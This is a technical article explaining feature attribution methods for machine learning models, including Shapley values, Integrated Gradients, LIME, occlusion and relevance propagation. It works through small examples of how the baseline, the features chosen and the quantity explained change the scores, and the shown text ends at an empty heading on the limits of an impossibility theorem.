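# Interpretability and feature attribution in supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning

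## What does it mean to explain a model by its features?

Feature attribution is a family of machine learning techniques that give each input of a model a number, meant to show how much that input mattered to the model's output. A model here is a function that a computer has fitted to data, with numbers as its inputs and outputs. When the function is a large neural network, nobody can tell from its millions of fitted parameters why a particular input led to a particular output. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes attribution as the predominant response to this problem in explainable AI.

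The terms interpretability, explanation and attribution are used loosely. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, treat interpretability as a property of a model, the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify its behaviour from its structure. Explanation is a broad category that includes rules, examples and counterfactuals ("with a higher income you would have got the loan"). Attribution is narrower, and means dividing one number that a model produces among its features. A feature is one input variable, such as a column in a table, a pixel, a word, or one component of what an agent observes. The number to be divided depends on how the model learned.

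### Three kinds of learning

Textbooks usually sort machine learning by the feedback available to the learner, as *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) does. In supervised learning the learner gets examples with the answers attached. Suppose a lender has ten thousand old applications, each listing income, debts, years in the current job and age, together with the loan officer's decision. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs match those decisions closely, in the hope that the match will carry over to applications it has never met. For a new applicant the model outputs, say, 0.8, its estimate of the probability of approval. That is the obvious number to divide among the four features. (The labels here record what officers decided. Whether the borrowers repaid is another matter, and a model can be accurate about the first and a poor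 guide to the second.)

Unsupervised learning looks for structure in inputs that come without answers. For example, a shop records how often each customer visits and how much each one spends, and an algorithm sorts similar customers into three groups. Its output for each customer is a group number, which is only a label, since swapping the numbers of groups 2 and 3 would leave the grouping unchanged. Feature attribution needs a quantity to divide among the features, so someone must first choose one that underlies the grouping. One candidate is the customer's distance from the centre of their own group. Another is how much farther away the next-nearest centre is; if the two distances are 3 and 5, the margin of 2 is divided between visits and spending. A third is a measure of how well the groups separate across all customers.

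In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment over time and must learn what to do from rewards, which are often delayed and sparse. For example, an agent in a maze might observe its row, its column and which neighbouring squares are walls, and then move, repeating this at each step. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the exit gives +10. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, usually with later rewards discounted. An agent that starts three moves from the exit and walks straight there gets an undiscounted return of 10 − 3 = 7. A value function gives the expected return from a state under a given policy, or an estimate of it.

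The maze therefore gives us several numbers to explain, including the probability that the policy assigns to "left", the return that follows, and the agent's estimate of that return. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts the field by whether researchers try to explain a single action, a particular sequence of interactions, or the whole policy. A loan classifier has no real counterpart to the sequence, because its output for one applicant does not determine who applies next.

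### Three choices behind every attribution

The best-known rules for splitting credit among features are Shapley values and gradients. Before applying any rule, we have to choose what quantity to split, which features to split it among, and what baseline to compare against.

The explained quantity is the single number to be divided among the features. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) points out that one can withhold inputs and observe the effect on a prediction, a measure of the model's error, a unit inside a neural network, or nearly any other function. The analyst must also choose the features, even when they look given, because the same information can be entered as one column or as five. The analyst also chooses the baseline, which is the reference input or distribution of inputs that represents a feature's absence.

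The baseline needs more explanation than the other two. Most trained models cannot run with an input missing, so removing an applicant's income means replacing it with another value. Sarpong and Commey list the usual replacements: zero, the population average, values drawn from the training data, or something suited to the material, such as a blurred copy of an image. A value drawn from the data could come from any past applicant, or only from applicants with similar debts, job and age, and the two procedures generally give different results when features are correlated. Covert and colleagues also describe a more drastic option, which is to train a separate model without the feature. The comparison is then between two models, so it no longer concerns only the original.

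Sarpong and Commey use a model that outputs the product of its two inputs. It can be read as a crude loan rule in which one input is 1 if the applicant has a steady job, the other is 1 if the applicant offers security, and the score is 1 only if both are. For an applicant who has both, compared with a baseline applicant who has neither, the score rises from 0 to 1. Neither feature raises the score without the other, so an attribution method that treats them equally gives each one half.

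If the baseline is instead an applicant who has a job and no security, the score still goes from 0 to 1, but the job is the same on both sides of the comparison, so security gets all the credit and the job gets none. Both attributions are correct, because they compare the same applicant, under the same model, with different baselines.

Changing the features can also change the attribution. Suppose the lender's form records security in two boxes, "pledge signed" and "valuation done", and the rule requires both. It still approves exactly the same people. Against a baseline with nothing present, each of the three features now has no effect without the other two, so each gets a third of the credit. The job's share has dropped from a half to a third because the form now splits security into two features.

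The attributions also depend on the quantity being explained. Suppose the loan officer had refused this applicant, and let the quantity be the model's correctness, which is 0 when its score agrees with the officer's decision and −1 when it does not. The score is 0 with both features absent, which agrees with the refusal, but 1 with both present, which does not. Job and security now get minus one half each, because together they raised the score and made the model wrong.

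| Explained quantity | Features | Baseline | Job | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | job, security | neither present | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Score | job, security | job only | 0 | 1 |
| Score | job, pledge, valuation | none present | 1/3 | 1/3 + 1/3 |
| Correctness | job, security | neither present | −1/2 | −1/2 |

Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that anyone who publishes a ranking or a heat map should publish those assumptions with it. This seems right, because a phrase like "the job contributed 50%" has no definite meaning until all three choices are stated.

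### Attributions, weights and training examples

An attribution is easy to confuse with a feature weight, which is a number that the model or algorithm uses to scale a feature. For example, a loan model might add 0.02 to the score for every thousand dollars of income. The weight is 0.02 for every applicant, but the attribution depends on the applicant's income and the baseline. If the baseline income is $40,000, an applicant who earns $50,000 gets an attribution of 0.2 for income, and one who earns $40,000 gets 0. If income is recorded in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, the weight becomes a thousand times smaller, but the attribution doesn't change.

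A large weight does not show that a feature carries information about the outcome. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model corrects each reading for the patient's age, which requires a non-zero weight on age. Someone who concluded from that weight that age predicts the disease would be wrong, even though the model uses age in its calculation.

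A local explanation covers one case, such as this applicant's score of 0.8. A global explanation covers the model's overall behaviour, such as how much less accurate it is over all applicants without a given feature. Local explanations do not simply add up to a global one. Suppose age adds 0.2 to the score of every applicant over forty and subtracts 0.2 from everyone else's, and the two groups are equally large. The average attribution to age is zero, but the average size of the attribution is 0.2. An analyst could report either figure as the global importance of age, and a reader who saw only the first would conclude that age hardly mattered. For a reinforcement learning agent, a local explanation covers why it took a particular action, and a global explanation describes its policy as a whole.

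All of this divides credit among the columns of the table. One can also divide it among the rows, and ask which past applications led the model to give this applicant 0.8. An application is then "absent" if the model never trained on it. If retraining without one old application would lower the score to 0.74, that application accounts for 0.06 by this measure. This explains the same score, but by where the model's behaviour came from, whereas input attribution explains it by what the finished model responds to. For an agent, the rows are past experiences, and Saulières notes that one earlier survey puts explanations by past experience in a separate category from feature importance.

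### Faithful and plausible explanations

Once an attribution's three choices are stated, we can judge how good it is by two standards, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) say must be kept separate in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states explicitly that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was correct.

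Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's ratings of explanations measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. They extend the point to tests of usefulness with an imaginary system that highlights words in a text. The system highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, and they make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

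The example is contrived, as they admit, but any correlation between good looks and correct answers would have the same effect on a smaller scale. They also argue that strict faithfulness is probably unattainable, since any explanation simplifies and leaves something out, and they would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs. Even that is difficult to measure, because nobody can observe the model's decision process directly. Researchers rely on proxies that make different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

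### Four inferences and the evidence they need

*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation can lead users to believe in a rationale that the model does not follow. False reassurance is a somewhat wider trouble. It is any conclusion that a model behaves well which the explanation does not support, and a perfectly faithful explanation can produce it too, if the reader infers more than the numbers warrant. Four such inferences are common:

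1. The model uses the right features.
2. The model ignores a forbidden feature.
3. The model will behave the same way elsewhere.
4. The agent pursues the intended goal.

Haufe and colleagues illustrate the first with a radiologist, who would probably trust a cancer diagnosis if the model had relied on a patch of tissue that the radiologist also considers cancerous. That trust is justified only if the heat map is faithful and there is evidence that the highlighted feature really is connected with the disease. The connection is a fact about patients, so no calculation on the model alone can supply that evidence. Because a patch contains many things, finding out whether the tumour or something beside it drives the output takes an intervention, a deliberate change to an input, or to the environment behind it, made to see how the model responds. For example, one could replace the tumour with healthy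 tissue, leave the rest of the image alone, and check whether the output falls. The inference is weaker still for the shop's customer groups, because there are no labels and "right" can only mean right for a purpose that somebody has to name.

A feature can have an attribution score of zero even when the model depends on it. In the second row of the table above, having a job scores zero under a rule that refuses everyone without one, only because the applicant and the baseline have the same job status. This matters for forbidden features, because people usually infer that a model ignores one from a score near zero. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, describe a hypothetical lender with a motive to exploit this. Its model has wrongly refused Ann, who is thirty, and a standard attribution method gives her age high importance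 because thirty is unusually young in the lender's data. The lender keeps the classifier, regroups age into "under 50" and "50 and above", and runs the explanation again. Age now ranks lower because being under fifty is ordinary in the data.

Better evidence would come from changing age alone, over its whole range and for many applicants, and finding that the output never changes, but this would rule out only direct use of age. Because years in the current job tend to rise with age, one would also have to check whether the model can reconstruct age from the remaining features, and whether its scores still differ by age among otherwise comparable applicants. A high attribution for a protected attribute doesn't prove discrimination either. Haufe and colleagues point out that it may reflect only a correction to another feature, as when a model uses age to adjust a blood pressure reading.

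Whether a model will behave the same in a new setting depends on its use of spurious features, which predict the right answer in the available data but have no lasting connection with it. Suppose one branch of the bank had a lenient officer, and the model has learned to approve whoever applies there. A faithful attribution might expose this, if the branch is a column in the table and the reader sees why it shouldn't count. The branch's absence from the top of the list is only weak evidence that the model will behave the same elsewhere, because the model could be picking up the same pattern through the applicant's postcode, and all the scores come from applications at the old bank under the old officers. Testing how the model behaves in the new setting requires labelled cases from there, preferably ones in which the suspect connection no longer holds.

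The last inference is from a saliency map, an attribution drawn as a heat map over an image's pixels, to an agent's goal. Suppose the maze agent sees the maze as an image, and the exit is always in the top right-hand corner during training. A saliency map that highlights the exit doesn't show that the agent is looking for it. A policy of heading for the top right-hand corner would choose the same moves and collect the same rewards in every training maze, and might well produce the same map. Saying that an agent has a goal is a claim about what it would do across many situations, including new ones, but the map only divides one number among the pixels in one situation. To tell the two policies apart, researchers have to move the exit and watch where the agent goes, then do the same with anything else that coincided with the exit in training. Strictly, the result holds only for the kinds of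 maze they tried.

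## How are feature scores computed for a model trained on labels?

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to divide a trained model's prediction, or its error, among the features. Many of them can be worked out by hand on a model with two inputs:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2^2$$

The input to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1. The baseline, for methods that need one, is (0, 0), where the output is 0.

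### Coefficients, trees and shuffled columns

A linear regression model computes $f(x) = b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$. The coefficient $w_j$ is a feature weight, the change in the prediction per unit of feature $j$. As in the income example earlier, multiplying the weight by the feature's difference from a baseline gives an attribution. If the baseline is the feature's average, the attribution is $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$. Lundberg and Lee (2017) point out in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that this equals the feature's Shapley value if the features are independent.

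Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, fitted a linear model to records of 442 diabetes patients, with ten features, to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. They used Lasso, a form of regression that sets some coefficients to exactly zero. It kept three: 399 for body mass index, 291 for one of the blood serum measurements and 4.9 for blood pressure. The other seven features have no effect on the predictions at all, so we know in advance what a method should report if its job is to find the features that the model uses. (The model explains only 35% of the variance in progression, so even a perfect account of it would be a poor account of the disease.)

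A decision tree splits the cases on one feature at a time and predicts the average label of the group in which a case ends up. It has no coefficients. The usual importance score, often called gain or impurity importance, adds up how much each split on a feature reduced the error in training, with splits that affect more cases counting for more. For the loan rule that approves only applicants with both a steady job and security, the variance of the decisions is 3/16 if the four possible combinations are equally common. A tree that splits on the job first removes 1/16 with that split and the remaining 1/8 with its second split, on security, so security gets twice the importance of the job. A tree that splits on security first makes the same decisions but gives the opposite ranking, so the score partly reflects the order in which training happened to build the tree.

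Permutation importance avoids this because it uses only the model's outputs. The analyst measures the model's error on labelled cases, shuffles one column so that each applicant gets somebody else's value, and measures the error again:

$$I_j = \text{error with column } j \text{ shuffled} - \text{original error}$$

In the loan example, shuffling the job column can only change decisions about applicants who have security. They make up half of all applicants, and on average half of them end up with the wrong job status, so accuracy drops from 100% to 75%. Shuffling security has the same effect, whichever feature the tree splits on first. The score is global and measures how much this model's accuracy depends on correct values in the shuffled column. Shuffling can also produce applicants who could not exist, such as a twenty-year-old with thirty years in the same job.

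### Gradients and occlusion

The gradient score for a feature is the partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_j$ at the input, which is the slope of the output as that feature alone changes. One backward pass through a neural network gives all the slopes, so this method is among those that need the least computation, even for an image with many thousands of pixels. In the example the slopes are $x_2^2 = 1$ and $2x_1x_2 = 2$, so the scores are (1, 2). If we raise $x_1$ to 1.01, the output becomes 1.01, and if we raise $x_2$ to 1.01 instead, it becomes about 1.02.

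A gradient only describes the effect of small changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-input network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input does, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero because a small change there has no effect, but the input still matters, since the output would be 0 if the input were 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input, another common score, also gives zero. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, which makes saliency maps less speckled, but the scores still only describe the model's behaviour close to the input.

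Occlusion replaces a feature with its baseline value and records the drop in output:

$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_j \text{ replaced})$$

For images, occlusion usually slides a patch across the picture and records the drop in the output at each position. In our example, setting either input to 0 takes the output from 1 to 0, so the scores are (1, 1). They add up to 2 although the output is 1, because occlusion counts the joint effect once for each feature. Occlusion can also give scores that are too low. If a lender approves anyone with a job or collateral, removing either one from an applicant who has both doesn't change the decision, so both features get a score of zero.

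### LIME

Occlusion hides one feature at a time. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, hides many combinations and fits a linear model to the results:

1. Decide what hiding a feature means. For text this can be deleting a word, and for an image it can be replacing a patch with the average of its surroundings.
2. Make many copies of the input with different features hidden, and run the model on each.
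3. Give each copy a weight $\pi_x(z)$ that is larger the more it resembles the original. Here $z$ is a list of switches, with 1 for a feature that is present and 0 for one that is hidden.
4. Fit the linear model $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_j \phi_j z_j$ to the outputs by minimising

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,[f(z) - g(z)]^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $f(z)$ is the model's output on that copy and $\Omega$ is a penalty that favours simple explanations. The coefficients $\phi_j$ are the attributions.

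Our example has only four combinations, and the output is 1 when both inputs are present and 0 otherwise. If we drop the penalty and halve a copy's weight for each hidden feature, LIME gives (2/3, 2/3). If all copies have the same weight, it gives (1/2, 1/2), and if the weights fall off very steeply, it approaches occlusion's (1, 1). The scores therefore depend on what the analyst counts as close to the input. The linear model also may not reproduce the prediction it is supposed to explain. With the halved weights, it gives 8/9 for the original input, where the real output is 1.

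### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan dealt with the flat-slope problem by averaging the gradient over the whole way from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. Their method, Integrated Gradients, multiplies that average by the distance the feature has travelled:

$$IG_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

For the network that levels off at 1, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average slope is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in output. In the two-input example, both inputs equal $\alpha$ along the path. The slope for $x_1$ is $\alpha^2$, which averages 1/3, and the slope for $x_2$ is $2\alpha^2$, which averages 2/3.

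These scores add up to 1, which is the value of $f(x) - f(x')$. The attributions always add up to this difference because, at each small step along the path, the change in output is the sum of every feature's slope times its movement. This property is called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations.

Any other path between the same two points would also give a complete set of scores, but would usually divide the total differently among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the straight line because it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that the method is unique. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) has since given four sets of conditions,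 each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a stated class of methods.

Even so, the path can pass through points that have little to do with the input. In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) moved a small bump in a model's output around a circle, always far from the input they were explaining. The attributions changed substantially when the bump crossed the line from the baseline to the input. If the baseline is a black image, every black pixel in the input gets a score of exactly zero, however much the model relies on it. Sarpong and Commey recommend a blurred or average image instead.

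### Shapley values and SHAP

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates it with a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties together have a majority, but no party has one alone. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, the second to join always provides the majority, and each party comes second in two of the six possible orders. All three therefore have a Shapley value of 1/3, including the one with two seats.

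For a model, the players are the features, and $v(S)$ is the output when the features in the set $S$ are present and the rest are hidden. With $d$ features in all, a feature's Shapley value is the amount that it adds to the output, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \text{ without } j} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)]$$

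The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$ in a random order. In our example, revealing $x_1$ first adds nothing, and then revealing $x_2$ adds 1. In the other order, $x_2$ adds nothing and $x_1$ adds 1, so each feature gets an average of 1/2.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the attributions add up to the output with all features present minus the output with none.
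- **Linearity:** the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate attributions.
- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every set of other features get the same attribution.
- **Nullity:** a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.

Splitting the total equally among all features would satisfy the first three axioms, but nullity rules this out. Satisfying the axioms does not guarantee a good explanation. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for sufficiently flexible models, methods that are complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at some common tasks.

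Lundberg and Lee brought Shapley values into wide use under the name SHAP. They showed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a sum of one term per feature, and that among explanations of this form, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the terms add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and the scores are consistent. Scores are consistent if a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features. Sarpong and Commey note that gain-based tree importance can be inconsistent.

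Exact Shapley values need $v(S)$ for all $2^d$ sets of features, which is over a million for twenty features. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP gets around this by running LIME's regression with a particular weight and no penalty:

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}$$

Here $|z|$ is the number of features present. The weight is infinite when all or none of the features are present, so the linear model must be exact in both cases. This regression gives the exact Shapley values if it uses all the sets, and an approximation if it uses a random sample of them. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) report in *shapr* that better sampling can match the accuracy of standard KernelSHAP with 5% to 50% of the sets. A later algorithm called TreeSHAP computes exact values quickly for models made of decision trees by using the structure of the trees.

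### Four answers for one prediction

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum | What the scores measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 2 | 3 | Effect of a small change, per unit |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 2 | Loss from hiding that feature alone |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | Share of the change when both inputs rise together |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | Average gain from revealing the feature |

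All four rows are right. They differ mainly in whether the square in $x_1x_2^2$ has any effect. Occlusion and Shapley values use the model's output only where each input is 0 or 1, and at those points $x_1x_2^2$ equals $x_1x_2$. The gradient and Integrated Gradients depend on slopes, which the square changes. If the exponent were 10 instead of 2, the gradient would be (1, 10) and Integrated Gradients would give (1/11, 10/11), while the other two rows would stay the same.

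Murphy and Shrestha describe SHAP and Integrated Gradients as two ways of moving from a reference point to the input. In the example, Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The Shapley value averages over two paths along the edges of the square, one through (1, 0) and one through (0, 1).

The gradient suits someone who is about to adjust an input slightly, and occlusion suits someone who might lose a whole sensor. Choosing between the last two rows, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, is harder. Sundararajan and colleagues, who designed Integrated Gradients, compare the two on a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one at every point on the line from the baseline after the start, while Shapley values give each input half.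 They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

### Two ways of hiding a feature

SHAP normally replaces a hidden feature with values from the data, in either of the two ways mentioned earlier. The conditional version averages only over cases that match the features still present:

$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

The marginal version draws the hidden values from the whole dataset:

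$$v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\text{hidden}})]$$

The conditional and marginal versions are the same if the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, then used the marginal one as an approximation because it is much easier to compute. Researchers have disputed since then whether the conditional version is the right one to approximate.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the marginal version. In their example the model is $f = X_1$, so it ignores $X_2$ completely, but in the data the two features are always equal, as if a form had recorded the same yes-or-no fact twice. Both are 1 in half of the cases and 0 in the rest. For an input of (1, 1), the conditional version gives:

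- with nothing known, the expected output is 1/2;
- with only $X_1$ known, it is 1;
- with only $X_2$ known, it is also 1, because $X_2 = 1$ tells us that $X_1 = 1$;
- with both known, it is 1.

Each feature adds 1/2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each gets 1/4, even though the model uses only $X_1$. In the marginal version, knowing $X_2$ leaves the expected output at 1/2, so $X_2$ gets 0 and $X_1$ gets 1/2.

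The conditional values still satisfy nullity, because the axioms apply to $v$, which depends on the data as well as the model. Janzing and colleagues argue that an explanation should describe only the model. A model's inputs cause its output, and changing one input inside the computer leaves the others unchanged, however they are related in the outside world. The marginal version calculates the effect of this kind of intervention. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in their diabetes model, where the conditional version gave non-zero scores to the seven features with zero coefficients. They warn that such scores could lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that a model uses a forbidden feature.

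The marginal version runs the model on inputs that cannot occur. Jullum and colleagues object that such inputs never appeared in training and that the model's output on them has little practical relevance. These inputs can change the scores. The model $f = X_1$ and a second model, $g = X_1X_2$, agree on every real case because the two features are always equal. At (1, 1), the conditional scores are (1/4, 1/4) for both models. The marginal scores are (1/2, 0) for $f$ and (1/4, 1/4) for $g$, and they differ only because the models give different outputs on impossible inputs such as (1, 0). *InstaSHAP* (2025) similarly argues that marginal and fixed-baseline methods put too much emphasis on a model's algebra and too little on the statistics of the data.

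The conditional version also has a practical problem, because the true conditional distribution is unknown and has to be estimated. The obvious estimate averages over the matching cases in the dataset. But if the features are precise measurements, such as blood pressure, a patient may not share an exact value with any other patient. Sundararajan and Najmi show that every feature then gets the same score, whatever the model. Avoiding this requires smoothing or a statistical model of the data, and the scores then depend on that choice too.

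I would use the marginal version to find out which columns a model reads, since a non-zero conditional score may only reflect a correlation. I would use the conditional version to find out how much knowing each fact about a person helps to predict the model's output for them. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, but Jullum and colleagues found that almost all the available software computes only the marginal one. They add that the main exception, a variant of TreeSHAP meant to estimate conditional values, is often severely biased.

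### Relevance propagation and attention weights

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with a neural network's output and passes it back through the layers until it reaches the inputs. Each unit divides the relevance it receives among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight on its connection to unit $j$ in the next layer, and $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$. The total relevance is the same in every layer. For example, suppose a network has inputs (2, 1) and two hidden units. The first hidden unit adds the inputs, giving 3, and the second subtracts the second input from the first, giving 1. The output is twice the first unit plus the second, or 7, so the hidden units get relevance 6 and 1. The first unit passes back 4 and 2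 to the inputs, and the second passes back 2 and −1, so the inputs get 4 + 2 = 6 and 2 − 1 = 1.

LRP scores cannot be computed from a formula such as $x_1x_2^2$ alone, because they may depend on the network that implements it. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a defect, since two networks that always give the same output can get different scores. Sarpong and Commey say that, for some standard rules and architectures, the scores do not depend on the implementation. DeepLIFT, a similar method, passes back the difference between the network's output for the given input and its output for a baseline input.

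Attention weights come from inside the model. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, represents each word by an embedding, a list of numbers, and updates it by mixing in information from other words. The attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share that word $j$ has in the update of word $i$:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{m})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{m})}, \qquad \text{update}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}v_j$$

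The model computes the lists $q$, $k$ and $v$ from the embeddings, and $m$ is the length of $q$ and $k$. The weights are feature weights rather than attributions, even though they add up to 1 for each word, like shares of credit. For example, if one word has weight 0.9 and value 0, and another has weight 0.1 and value 10, the update is 1 and comes entirely from the word with the smaller weight. After the first layer, each position also holds a mixture of several words, so attention to a position is no longer attention to one word.

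Attention rollout deals with the mixing by averaging each layer's attention table $A$ with the identity matrix $I$, which represents what a word keeps of itself, and then multiplying the resulting tables, $(A + I)/2$, across successive layers. It still leaves out the values. Sarpong and Commey also cite findings that quite different attention patterns can produce nearly the same predictions, though other researchers defend attention as one plausible explanation among several.

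### Shared assumptions and current use

Sarpong and Commey's taxonomy groups these methods by the choices that the analyst has to make:

| Family | Examples | Main choices |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP | How to hide features |
| Path | Integrated Gradients | Baseline and path |
| Gradient and back-propagation | Gradients, SmoothGrad, LRP, DeepLIFT | Amount of noise, or the rule for passing credit back |
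| Perturbation | Occlusion, LIME | Replacement values, and which altered inputs to try |

Some methods in different rows are nearly the same. KernelSHAP is LIME with a particular weighting, and occlusion is the one term of the Shapley sum in which every other feature is already present. In networks that use only ReLU units (which keep positive values and set negative ones to zero) and have no constant terms, a standard version of LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input. For example, the small network above has gradient (3, 1), and multiplying it by the inputs (2, 1) gives 6 and 1 again. Agreement between these two methods on such a network therefore doesn't independently confirm either. Disagreement between methods is also hard to interpret, and Sarpong and Commey advise first checking that both explain the same output with the same features and baseline.

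For tabular data, the taxonomy lists TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME as the preferred methods, and Jullum and colleagues name the Python library shap as the most popular software for Shapley values. For images, it lists Integrated Gradients and several related methods, along with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network to make a coarse heat map. In 2026, Murphy and Shrestha tested a new image method against plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and four variants of Integrated Gradients, so the older methods still serve as baselines. For transformers that classify text, the taxonomy lists Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, a form of LRP and attention rollout. It lists no preferred method for large language models because of the computation required, the randomness of generated text and the difficulty of choosing a word fragment, a word or a whole passage as the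 feature.

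## What can a feature score not tell you about a predictor?

Much of the case for Shapley values and Integrated Gradients rests on the axioms they satisfy. Sarpong and Commey suggest that asking which of two conflicting methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. But people who read feature scores usually want to know something about the model, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise this applicant's score, or whether the output depends on the branch at all. The theorem by Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim mentioned earlier shows that two of these axioms, completeness and linearity, can make such questions impossible to answer from the feature scores.

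### What completeness and linearity rule out

Completeness, as before, fixes the sum of the scores. If the baseline is a distribution of inputs $X$, the sum is the output minus the average output over that distribution:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - E[f(X)]$$

Linearity is the Shapley axiom that a feature's score in a sum of models is the sum of its scores in each model. The proof also requires that a term containing only one feature affect only that feature's score. This holds for Integrated Gradients and the marginal version of SHAP.

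With one feature there is nothing to divide, so completeness alone fixes the score. Let the baseline be uniform between −1 and 1, and let the input be 0. For $f(x) = x$, the output is 0 and the baseline average is also 0, so the score is 0, although the slope is 1. Now take a plateau $p(x)$ that equals 1 up to $|x| = 0.4$, falls in a straight line to 0 at $|x| = 0.6$, and stays there. Its average is 0.5, so the score at 0 is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, although small changes to the input have no effect whatever. A constant function and the sum of $x$ and the plateau complete the picture:

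| Model | Slope at 0 | Score at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| constant | 0 | 0 |
| $x$ | 1 | 0 |
| $p(x)$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| $p(x) + x$ | 1 | 0.5 |

A score of 0.5 alone is not enough to tell whether the slope is 0 or 1, and a score of 0 is no more informative. Every complete method gives these scores. The plain gradient, which is not complete, gives the slope itself.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result as a hypothesis test. Suppose a user wants to know whether a model is flat in income near a particular applicant or has a slope of 1. The user applies some rule that turns the scores into an answer, possibly with an element of chance. The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it answers "slope" when there is one, and its specificity is the probability that it answers "flat" when the model is flat. Both are calculated for whichever model the rule handles worst. A user who ignores the scores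 and answers "slope" with probability 0.7 has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The theorem is that no rule based on complete and linear scores can improve on this trade-off:

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

It makes two assumptions. First, for each hypothesis, the model class must include models that satisfy it near the input and behave differently elsewhere. Piecewise linear functions with enough pieces meet this condition, and neural networks easily do. Second, the baseline must give some weight to inputs outside the neighbourhood in question.

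The proof starts with one flat model and one sloped model. We add to one of them a function of a single feature that is constant near the input and varies farther away. This doesn't change the model's local behaviour, but it changes the baseline average and so can shift that feature's score by any amount. The plateau in the table has this effect. We repeat this for each feature until the two models have identical scores. Any rule then returns "slope" with the same probability $q$ for both models, so its sensitivity is at most $q$ and its specificity at most $1 - q$.

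### How far the theorem reaches

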